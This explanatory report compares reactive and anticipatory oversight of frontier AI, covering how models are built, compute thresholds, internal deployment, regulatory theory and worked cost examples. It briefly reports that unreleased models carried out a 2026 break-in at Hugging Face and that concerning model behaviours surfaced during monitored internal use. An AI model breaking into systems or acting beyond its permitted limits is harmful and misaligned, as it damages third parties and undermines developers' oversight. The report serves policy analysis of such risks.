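# Reactive and anticipatory oversight of AI, and what regulators know about how AI is built

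## How a frontier model is built and when an overseer can see it

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, sell access to them and use them in their own work. Governments that want to limit the harm these models might do can wait until a model is in public use and respond to what it does, or they can set requirements earlier, while the company is still training the model, testing it or using it in-house. Which approach works better depends a good deal on what an official could see at each stage.

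The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts and published in February of that year, divides the making of an AI system into six stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring with updates. In practice the stages overlap, and developers go back and forth between them. Testing inside the company and the company's own use of the model, which both matter a lot to an overseer, are not listed as separate stages.

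### Data and the large training run

A model is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, the developer feeds the network a very large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts that text badly. Choosing this text is the earliest decision that affects safety, since the developer can remove passages containing dangerous knowledge before the network processes them.

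Meta's Llama Team (2024) described this work at unusual length in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a paper on its 2024 family of models. The team reported collecting about 15 trillion tokens, the fragments into which software cuts text before training (roughly four characters each in English). It dropped websites with a lot of personal information or adult content, deleted near-duplicate documents, and removed lines that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. It used an older model, Llama 2, to grade pages, and trained some of its quality filters on those grades. It then trained small models on different data mixtures to predict how a large model would perform, and settled on roughly 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual text.

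All this leaves extensive records inside a company, such as filter code, lists of excluded sites and results of trial runs. The engineers who did the work know what they removed and why, but outsiders usually get only a paragraph or two of description. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (the document that describes a model's tests, limits and safeguards) for Claude Mythos Preview. The card describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It names Anthropic's web crawler, whose visits website owners can recognise, but the passage on training data gives no quantities or proportions.

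The large training run, or pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers make the main decisions before it starts. Meta's team ran small-scale experiments to find the best network size for its budget and arrived at 405 billion parameters. It also rejected a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each token, because it expected a plainer design to train more stably.

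During the training run, the company saves copies of the unfinished model, called snapshots, and tests them. Insiders can therefore learn a lot about a model long before it is finished. For example, Anthropic's staff saw early signs while training Mythos Preview that its general abilities would be very strong. Outsiders can see data centres and chip purchases, but can learn little from them about what a company is training.

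### Training compute

One quantity from the training run has become important to regulators, mostly because it is a single number that a company can estimate in advance. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A rule of thumb gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

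The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. The network uses about 2 to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds another 4.

For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the sum is

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

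which matches the figure Meta published. Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The Llama 3 figure lies above the 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and below the 10²⁶ in California's frontier AI law, SB 53.

The arithmetic is easy, but the result depends on choosing the right inputs. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows this convention in its estimates. One model in its comparison, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token, and its developers trained it on 17 trillion tokens. That gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the European threshold. An official who mistakenly used all 400 billion parameters would get about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold.

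The formula also leaves out much of what now makes a model capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. Pre-training has kept growing too, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports the experts' estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, calls such thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It advises policymakers to be ready to replace the measure itself as well as update the number.

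An outsider needs the two inputs to do this calculation, and Meta published them for Llama 3. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. Nobody can do the calculation for those models from published figures, so a regulator has to accept the company's answer or ask for the records behind it.

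### Post-training and internal testing

A freshly pre-trained network continues whatever text it receives and does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant. Developers change that in post-training, the training that follows the first large run. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on chosen examples, such as good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on human preferences or, for mathematics and code, on whether a program can confirm that the answer is right. Meta put Llama 3 through several rounds of post-training and built in its safety measures at this stage.

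At this stage the company decides which requests the model should refuse and what character it should have. Anthropic publishes its intentions in a document called the constitution, but the reward data and the intermediate versions of the model stay inside the company. One of those versions, called "helpful-only", has no safeguards, and Anthropic uses it in some of its tests for dangerous abilities.

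Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. Testing before release or internal use is called pre-deployment evaluation. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task, attempts by outside experts to provoke harmful behaviour, and assessments by third parties, including government bodies. Under the company's process, subject specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision about risk. People further from this process know less about the model. The specialists have the raw results, the outside testers know the areas they examined, and the public reads a system card that deals mainly with the final snapshot.

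Fuller access to the records would help an overseer only partly, though, because the company itself lacks some of the information an overseer needs at this stage. Anthropic wrote in the same card that the model had reached the top of many of its objectively scored tests, so the company had to rely on noisy trends and its own staff's impressions. Late in the process, it had also found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

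### Internal deployment

The company often starts using the model for its own work well before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same definition but adds that the system must already be doing useful work, which distinguishes it from a tool still being built.

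Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deliberately leave the word "exclusively" out of their definition of internal deployment. A model on sale to the public may also be writing the training code for its successor, and a definition limited to models used only inside the company would miss it. They define internal deployment by the model's task instead: AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, or maintaining the company's core infrastructure. This seems right for oversight, since much of the risk depends on what the model can reach inside the company, whoever else is using it. In this wider sense, internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, often before or without public release.

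Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that run with fewer restrictions than the public versions and can read proprietary code, alter experimental code and launch training runs. Some employees can rewrite a system's standing instructions, which gives a malicious or careless insider a way to cause harm that no customer has.

Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the model's system card on 7 April. It had first held a 24-hour internal review, the first time it had done so. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card's chapter on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), a team ran about a dozen checks in parallel during the review and found no coherent harmful goals. The review missed the most concerning behaviours, which were found only afterwards, while staff were using the model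 under monitoring.

Internal models can also be far ahead of those on sale. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders sometimes see such a model's output but not the model itself. For example, an Anthropic mathematician working with an unreleased research version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

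Once a model is public, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, so information about it comes out whether or not its developer wants it to. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such information, and that a regulator cannot independently find out which internal systems exist. Outsiders rely largely on what companies choose to say. For example, Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's remark that its researchers had used its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug a training run, and Anthropic's remark that its staff had used Mythos widely in the later part of the model's development.

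Charnock and colleagues would like companies to report, among other things, how long internal models work without human steering and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Companies have some real reasons to hold back, since such figures could expose business plans, and a visible shift of computing power to internal use might push rivals to automate their own research faster. Charnock and colleagues answer that the public could get summaries while regulators and trusted third parties get the detail. They concede that a company could still be embarrassed if a regulator dislikes what it finds.

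### Release and later changes

Before the public uses a model, developers usually build a system around it, with an interface, filters and connections to other software. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models. At this stage developers decide who gets access and with which safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a single underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, which happened on average in under 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A test result for "the model" means little unless the tester specifies which form they used.

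Meta, by contrast, published the weights of Llama 3. Outsiders can examine the model on their own machines, which gives them some of the access Meta has. But nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

Developers also keep changing a model after its release. They fine-tune it again, attach new tools and databases, and adjust the filters. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, version 5.1 on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports that the company had retuned the safeguards to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch, and that users at every access level could now search source code for vulnerabilities. Staff were meanwhile working with the next version, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions software migrations that the company's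 engineers completed with the new model during prerelease testing.

Outsiders can read announcements like these, but a small change to a filter or to a system's hidden instructions may leave no public trace. Kwon and Casper argue that systems probably change even faster inside the company, because no customers depend on a stable version and no launch date forces anyone to pause and assess the system.

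### Reactive and anticipatory oversight

Reactive oversight responds to what a released system does. Its tools include complaints, incident investigations, lawsuits, recalls and fines. Anticipatory oversight applies before harm occurs, during training, testing, internal use or the decision to release.

Drug approval is largely anticipatory. Kwon and Casper note that a drug company must submit detailed trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. The company cannot put a new drug on general sale until the agency approves it. Product recalls are reactive. A carmaker, for example, takes cars back for repair after reports of a fault accumulate. Neither approach fits AI well. An approved drug stays the same substance, whereas Fable had two successors within five months. A recall depends on the seller being able to get the product back. A company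 can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot take back weights that are already public.

Most systems mix reactive and anticipatory oversight. Drug regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug, and can withdraw it because of them. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues recommend more transparency about testing before release and more evaluation by third parties. They also recommend a system for reporting harm after release, since even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious outcome. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should carry out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety tests before deployment and reports when a model causes serious harm.

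Some events don't fit the definitions neatly, because a model can do damage before its release. Mills notes that unreleased models carried out the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An inquiry into such a case reacts to past harm, but it examines what a company did during testing, which rules for products on the market may not cover.

### A gap in time and a gap in knowledge

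Rules tend to arrive after the models they should govern. Scholars of regulation call the general tendency of technology to change faster than its rules the pacing problem. Delay is not always negligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may impose useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. But part of the lag comes from the stage at which the rules apply. Kwon and Casper trace much of current AI regulation to assumptions from product markets, where development ends before deployment begins and duties start when the product goes on sale. Those assumptions fail when a company uses a model for weeks before launching it.

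Overseers also know less than developers about how models are built. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most advanced models, especially those used internally. This is partly because overseers have limited access to documents and partly because the companies, as Singer and colleagues observe, hold much of the relevant technical expertise.

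Officials' lack of early access and their lack of technical skill need different remedies. An official with the legal right to inspect a training run would still have to make sense of snapshots, filter code and reward data. A highly skilled official whose powers began at release could have fully understood the Mythos Preview card, but only six weeks after Anthropic's staff started using the model.

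## What theory says about acting before or after harm

Early access to a model is of little use to officials who cannot yet tell what harm they should be preventing. David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's development, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

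Control gets harder because the technology becomes entrenched. People arrange their work around it, so undoing it means undoing those arrangements too. With a language model, for example, schools might have rewritten their coursework, or companies might have let go of the staff who used to do the job.

Collingridge trusted forecasts less than the ability to correct mistakes cheaply, although people often cite his dilemma as a reason to regulate early. He advised keeping several technical options open, moving in small steps and preferring projects with low fixed costs. He judged decisions by their "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if they turn out to be wrong. He was wary of technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle, because changing course is so expensive.

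Frontier AI is a mixed case by these criteria. The data centres and large training runs have most of the features Collingridge distrusted. A model on its developer's own servers is fairly easy to control until customers depend on it, but published weights are almost impossible to control. Collingridge also thought that competition makes correction harder, because rivals put their effort into perfecting one path and stop exploring others. This seems to describe the several companies training ever larger versions of similar networks.

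The dilemma is in one respect less severe for AI than for a reactor design. New models appear every few months, so what officials learn from one model after its release gives them early knowledge about the next. Collingridge's approach allows for this. Genus and Stirling explain that the knowledge that helps people avoid big mistakes can come from a class of similar decisions, even when nobody has operated the technology in question. But a new model may have abilities that none of its predecessors had, and past incidents are a poor guide to those.

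### The pacing problem and anticipatory governance

Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if legislatures could act immediately. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, added that legislatures are getting slower while technology speeds up. Legislatures are often gridlocked, agencies find it hard to change their rules, and courts take years. Marchant expected that some problems would fall under obsolete rules and others would have no meaningful oversight.

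*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, gives an example from American air pollution law. Congress tied certain duties to the existing ozone standard and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. Congress could have avoided that mistake without predicting any invention. Tekla Emborg describes a more forgivable mistake in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act covered systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT came out after that, and in late 2023 negotiators were still arguing about what to do with frontier models.

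Marchant's remedies include faster rule-making, specialised courts, compulsory reviews, statutes that expire unless legislators renew them, and broad principles in place of detailed instructions. These make rules easier to correct, as Collingridge wanted to do for technologies. Emborg points out that governments could also narrow the gap between technology and law by slowing development or deployment, and thinks policymakers dismiss this too readily. Speeding up the law also has drawbacks. For example, letting the European Commission amend the list of high-risk uses on its own saves years, but it takes decisions away from elected legislators, who can then only object or revoke the delegation.

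Even a legislature that acts quickly needs to know what to legislate about, a problem the political scientist David Guston addressed in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2013). The paper defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". This capacity consists of foresight (exploring several plausible futures without predicting which will happen), engagement with the public, and integration, which brings social scientists and engineers together while a technology is being developed. Anticipatory governance is much broader than anticipatory oversight of AI companies, and it need not impose a duty on anyone.

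*The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* (Ahern, 2025) brings the idea closer to regulators' daily work and adds experiments and learning to foresight. Foresight may first lead an agency to hire people and direct money towards a field that is only starting to matter, rather than straight to a new rule. This answers Collingridge quite well, because an agency can prepare for several futures without knowing which one it will get. It is less clear whether this changes what companies do. Ahern finds that even governments that advertise agile governance are often at an early stage. Genus and Stirling report complaints that public engagement exercises stay marginal while the important commitments are made elsewhere, often further upstream, which for AI would mean inside the companies.

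### When lawsuits are enough

Reactive oversight can prevent harm as well as respond to it, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. If that reason were strong enough, nobody would need to inspect anything in advance. Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published as a journal article in 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm in full, whether it would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run.

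The case for liability is stronger when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because liability leaves the choice of precautions to the companies. AI developers know more than regulators about their own models, but they do not always know enough, as Anthropic's oversights in testing Mythos Preview showed. In an extension of Shavell's model, the regulator knows something about the danger that companies do not, so a rule can correct for their ignorance. A government with secret intelligence about weapons programmes might know something about biological or cyber risks that developers do not, but it is unlikely to have that advantage on how a model behaves in ordinary use.

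The chance of a suit depends on whether victims can trace the harm. Shavell mentions health and environmental risks, where the source may be obscure or the damage thinly spread. A person who loses savings to a fraudulent message will often not know whether a model wrote it, or which one. A break-in that leaves detailed computer logs is easier to trace to someone.

In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell shows that liability costs less to run than regulation because courts examine a company's conduct only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to check conduct whether or not anything goes wrong. The saving is large for activities that millions of people carry on, such as driving, but much smaller for frontier AI, which only a few companies develop.

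The remaining condition, the ability to pay, matters most for catastrophes. A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts it in a formula. Let x be spending on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm. Society is best off when the company chooses x to make this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × h

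The company, however, minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that someone sues after an accident and y is everything the company owns. The term min(h, y) means the smaller of the two, since a court cannot collect more than the company has.

Suppose a company worth $1bn sells a product that could do $10bn of harm. If a lawsuit is certain, the company faces a tenth of the cost. If the chance of a suit is one half, it faces an expected twentieth. A precaution that costs $50m and lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point would save society an expected $100m. It would save the company at most $10m, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. Higher damages would make no difference, because the company would already lose everything it has if it were sued.

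Regulation has a different defect in the same model. The regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard that suits the average company. Safer companies then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones spend too little. Shavell concludes that using both systems together is usually best. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would alone, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies above it. If companies have too few assets or are too unlikely to be sued, none of them exceeds the standard, so liability adds nothing.

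For AI, this suggests leaving many ordinary, traceable harms mainly to the courts and adding rules in advance for harms larger than a developer could pay for. Legal scholars have reached similar conclusions by a different argument. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites Matthew Scherer's point that although an AI system is difficult to control once it exists, this doesn't make its development any harder to direct beforehand.

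Insurance may be a way around the limit on assets. An insurer that would have to pay a large claim has reason to inspect the customer first and to charge more for carelessness. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) prefers insurance to newer market-based schemes on the grounds that it is a mature industry that governments already know how to regulate, but the paper does not compare it in detail with licensing or direct supervision. The approach needs willing insurers, and some major ones have recently been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from their corporate policies.

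### Economic models of AI regulation

In Shavell's model, companies know how likely they are to cause harm. Nobody knows this for AI, so recent models drop that assumption and describe how a society should act while it learns the risk.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, and they call that discovery a disaster. Their results depend mainly on two assumptions. The damage grows in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. They give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

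Society learns by watching. Let μ be the current belief that a disaster is coming and λ the rate at which it would arrive if it is. Every quiet year lowers the belief:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their numerical example, the belief starts at 20 percent. If a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so λ is 0.05. By the formula, the belief falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40.

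A planner who cares about everyone moves a sector to the new technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector is stuck)

where η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. If η were zero, the right-hand side would vanish and the planner would adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one. The whole case for delay in this model rests on irreversibility.

The best path is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In the example, half of the adopting sectors get stuck with the new technology, and damages run from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. Adoption is slower in the second case because a faster-improving technology also does more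 damage when it goes wrong, while its benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay reduces their value only slightly. When damages are small relative to output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

Private companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, pervasive disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax for each sector would fix this but requires detailed knowledge of the damage. A single tax for everyone can delay adoption but cannot change the order. Banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date can change the order, and some ban of this kind is always better than doing nothing.

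Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about these conclusions, and the 40 and 60 years in particular depend on parameters that nobody knows well. A more basic problem is that, in the model, society learns just as quickly when nobody uses the technology. They defend this simplification by saying that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they leave learning from early use for later work.

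According to the literature review in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by the economist Joshua Gans finds that faster adoption can be the better policy when people learn about AI's social costs by using it and can reverse their decision. Acemoglu and Lensman favour delay because they assume that some adoption is permanent, so their result conflicts with Gans's less than it first appears to. In a 2024 article for Project Syndicate, Gans accepted that unintended consequences are often hard to reverse. He recommended small experiments while people can still limit the damage, along with ways of making adoption itself more reversible.

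Gans (2024) also favours after-the-fact instruments, particularly liability, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, which models a choice between two competing lines of research. The best approach, however, depends on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits.

Guerreiro and colleagues explain why liability might fail even for a company rich enough to pay. In their model, a developer first decides how many people get a new system, and later whether to release it to everyone or withdraw it. A limited first release, which they call beta testing, may reveal how much the system harms people who never chose to use it. The developer expects less of this harm than the rest of society does.

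Making a developer pay for all the harm it causes works perfectly if the developer and society agree about the risk, but not if they disagree. In an invented example, society puts the chance of a $10bn accident at 2 percent and the developer puts it at 0.5 percent. Society expects to lose $200m, but the developer expects to pay only $50m, so it will release a product worth $100m. A tax in advance could correct for the developer's optimism only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers would have reason to pretend to be more pessimistic to lower their tax.

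The paper's solution has two steps. First, the regulator either permits release or requires a trial on a limited number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to approve the system or withdraw it. The regulator never needs to know what the developer believes. The 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* concluded instead that neither approval nor compulsory testing is enough by itself, and that testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome when tests are cheap. Because the paper's conclusion changed so much between versions, it would be unwise to base a policy on any single model of this kind.

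The trial in this model exposes real people to the system, so it is more like a small release than a laboratory test. Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented the idea, people often found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. They now point to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. In their model, an unregulated developer uses a larger trial group than is best for society, because it ignores most of the harm to outsiders. The second step requires that someone can withdraw the system, which rules out models with published weights.

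Later work mostly refines the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, which finds that capping the number of users and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in works well even when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns. They also cite Lian and Schaab (2026), who study how competition between countries changes each government's incentives to regulate. The models above leave out this competition, which could undermine a policy of patience if other countries don't adopt the same policy.

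### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the best-known version of the argument for waiting in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that governments should deal with problems as they come up, unless someone can make a compelling case that a particular invention will do serious harm. He warned that if a society bases its policy on worst-case scenarios, the best outcomes will never happen. The losses from caution are also easy to miss, because people who would have benefited from a product that never appeared don't know to complain.

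Early rules can contain lasting mistakes. If the European Commission's 2021 proposal had become law unchanged, it would have regulated AI on the assumption that each system has a specific purpose, just as that stopped being true of the most important systems. Early rules also depend heavily on whoever is the expert at the time. Genus and Stirling recount what Collingridge called the "Kehoe problem", named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings determined a threshold for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong. In AI, most of the people who could advise on a threshold work or used to work for the companies it would apply to.

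A related worry is that regulation favours incumbents, because large companies can afford lawyers, testing teams and long approvals, and small rivals often cannot. The strictest proposals would increase this advantage. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes approval regulation, based partly on aircraft certification, under which a developer would need a government licence at three points: before training, before publishing weights and before selling access. The developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release, before development starts. The first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, applies here because developers themselves discover some of what a model can do only while training it.

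Law can still apply while regulators wait. In the introduction to the book by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland considers a version of this approach in which law covers familiar disputes over contracts, injuries and patents from the start, provides for monitoring of intrinsically dangerous research, and addresses the technology itself only when it nears the market. This seems sensible for most inventions, and it spares officials from studying hundreds of projects that will come to nothing.

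Perhaps the strongest point is that people learn things from using a model that no test would show them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that serious risks are real and that the only way to address them properly is to "ship product and learn". Millions of users will try things that no testing team thought of. A regulator that keeps a model off the market to avoid unknown harms may therefore not find out what those harms are.

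### Replies, and rules that produce evidence

Technologies lock in errors too, and it is often easier to repeal a law than to recall a product. Askland's own reply to the wait-for-the-market position is that officials who follow a technology early will understand it better when it arrives, and may be able to influence its design before other systems depend on it. Regulators who wait until the last moment can even delay a launch if they have to learn the subject from scratch.

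Ahern argues that slow regulation can also protect established companies, because the old rules were written around them, and that uncertainty about which rules apply deters newcomers. As a case where standing back went badly, she cites cryptocurrency trading, which many regulators had left outside their remit until the exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022. For AI, a law can spare small companies by applying only above a certain size or amount of training compute, which partly answers the objection that early rules favour incumbents. Requiring a licence before training would be harder to defend against that objection than requiring companies to publish test results.

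The case for learning from use is strong for harms that are frequent, small and reversible, but much weaker for rare catastrophes. If each new model had a 2 percent chance of causing one, ten releases in a row would pass without incident about 82 percent of the time. If the chance were 10 percent, which almost anyone would consider alarming, ten releases would still pass without incident about 35 percent of the time. A clean record of that length is therefore weak evidence that the danger is tolerable, and the first clear sign that it isn't may be the catastrophe itself. People who disagree about early regulation often seem to have different harms in mind, with one side thinking of bad advice and biased decisions and the other of biological weapons.

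Governments facing the evidence dilemma can require companies to produce evidence instead of waiting for it to emerge. Singer and colleagues interpret California's SB 53 as an example of this approach. The law lets companies design their own ways of managing risk, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind their choices and gives government bodies the power to check those disclosures. Future rules can then draw on this evidence. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

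In Collingridge's terms, a disclosure rule like this has a low control cost. If officials ask for the wrong information, they can ask for something else next year, and the companies have lost some staff time. The rule also avoids most of Thierer's objection, because nobody needs permission to release anything. For the same reason, it cannot stop a company from going ahead with a dangerous release. It also depends on officials who can interpret the disclosures.

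Regulatory sandboxes create evidence that would not otherwise exist by letting a company try a product on a limited number of users under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator introduced one in 2015, and Guerreiro and colleagues count more than 50 regulators that have followed. Sandboxes suit harms that show up at small scale. But if a model could help someone build a weapon, one malicious user is enough to cause harm, and a trial with a few thousand well-behaved users might reveal nothing.

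### What a test before release is worth

An invented example shows how to weigh these arguments. Suppose a government requires every new frontier model to pass a test before release. Each model has a 2 percent chance of causing $10bn of harm. The test delays every model, at a cost of $100m per model. It also wrongly holds back 10 percent of the safe models, at a cost of $500m each.

Without a test, the expected harm is 2 percent of $10bn, or $200m per model. A test that catches 60 percent of dangerous models avoids $120m of that. But delay costs $100m and false alarms cost another $49m (98 percent × 10 percent × $500m), so the rule loses $29m per model on average. If the test catches 90 percent, it avoids $180m of harm and the rule gains $31m. The rule breaks even when the test catches about 75 percent.

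Changing one assumption at a time gives a sense of which arguments matter most:

| Assumption | Test catches 60% | Test catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| As above | −$29m | +$31m |
| Chance of harm is 4 percent | +$92m | +$212m |
| A fast response after release prevents half the harm | −$89m | −$59m |
| Developer's own calculation, if it can lose at most $1bn | −$137m | −$131m |

At a 4 percent chance of harm, even the mediocre test is worthwhile, so the dispute about testing the models depends partly on the dispute about how dangerous they are. A good emergency response weakens the case for the test, which is Gans's point about reversibility. Such a response may be impossible once a model's weights are published, in which case the first row is more realistic.

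The last row shows Shavell's problem again, for a developer that bears the costs of delay and false alarms but can lose only its $1bn of assets if the model does harm. Even the better test would save this developer just $18m in expected payments and cost it $149m. The developer would therefore not run the test voluntarily, although society would gain if it did.

In some ways, the example overstates the value of testing. It assumes that a dangerous model does no harm once the test has caught it, and that all the harm would have come after release, but in the Hugging Face break-in, some of the harm came before release. It also leaves out what officials learn from running the test, which could improve a later one and might justify a small loss at first. Experiments are needed to find out how good current tests are.

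## Measurements of how far rules trail the technology

Measuring the pacing problem requires knowing how fast AI models improve and how long it takes to make a law. The time to make a law is easy to measure because legislatures record the dates of their actions. Measuring how fast models improve depends on what counts as improvement, and the best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

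### The length of tasks that models can complete

METR rates a task by how long it takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

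chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon", h, is the task length at which its chance of success is one half. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks close to that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time, since the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

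METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays its main figures from press coverage. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent with METR's earlier estimate of GPT-5's horizon. A 40-hour week is about 17 times that estimate, and a 17-fold increase in 15 months requires slightly more than four doublings, or one every 3.6 months.

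Growth used to be slower. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

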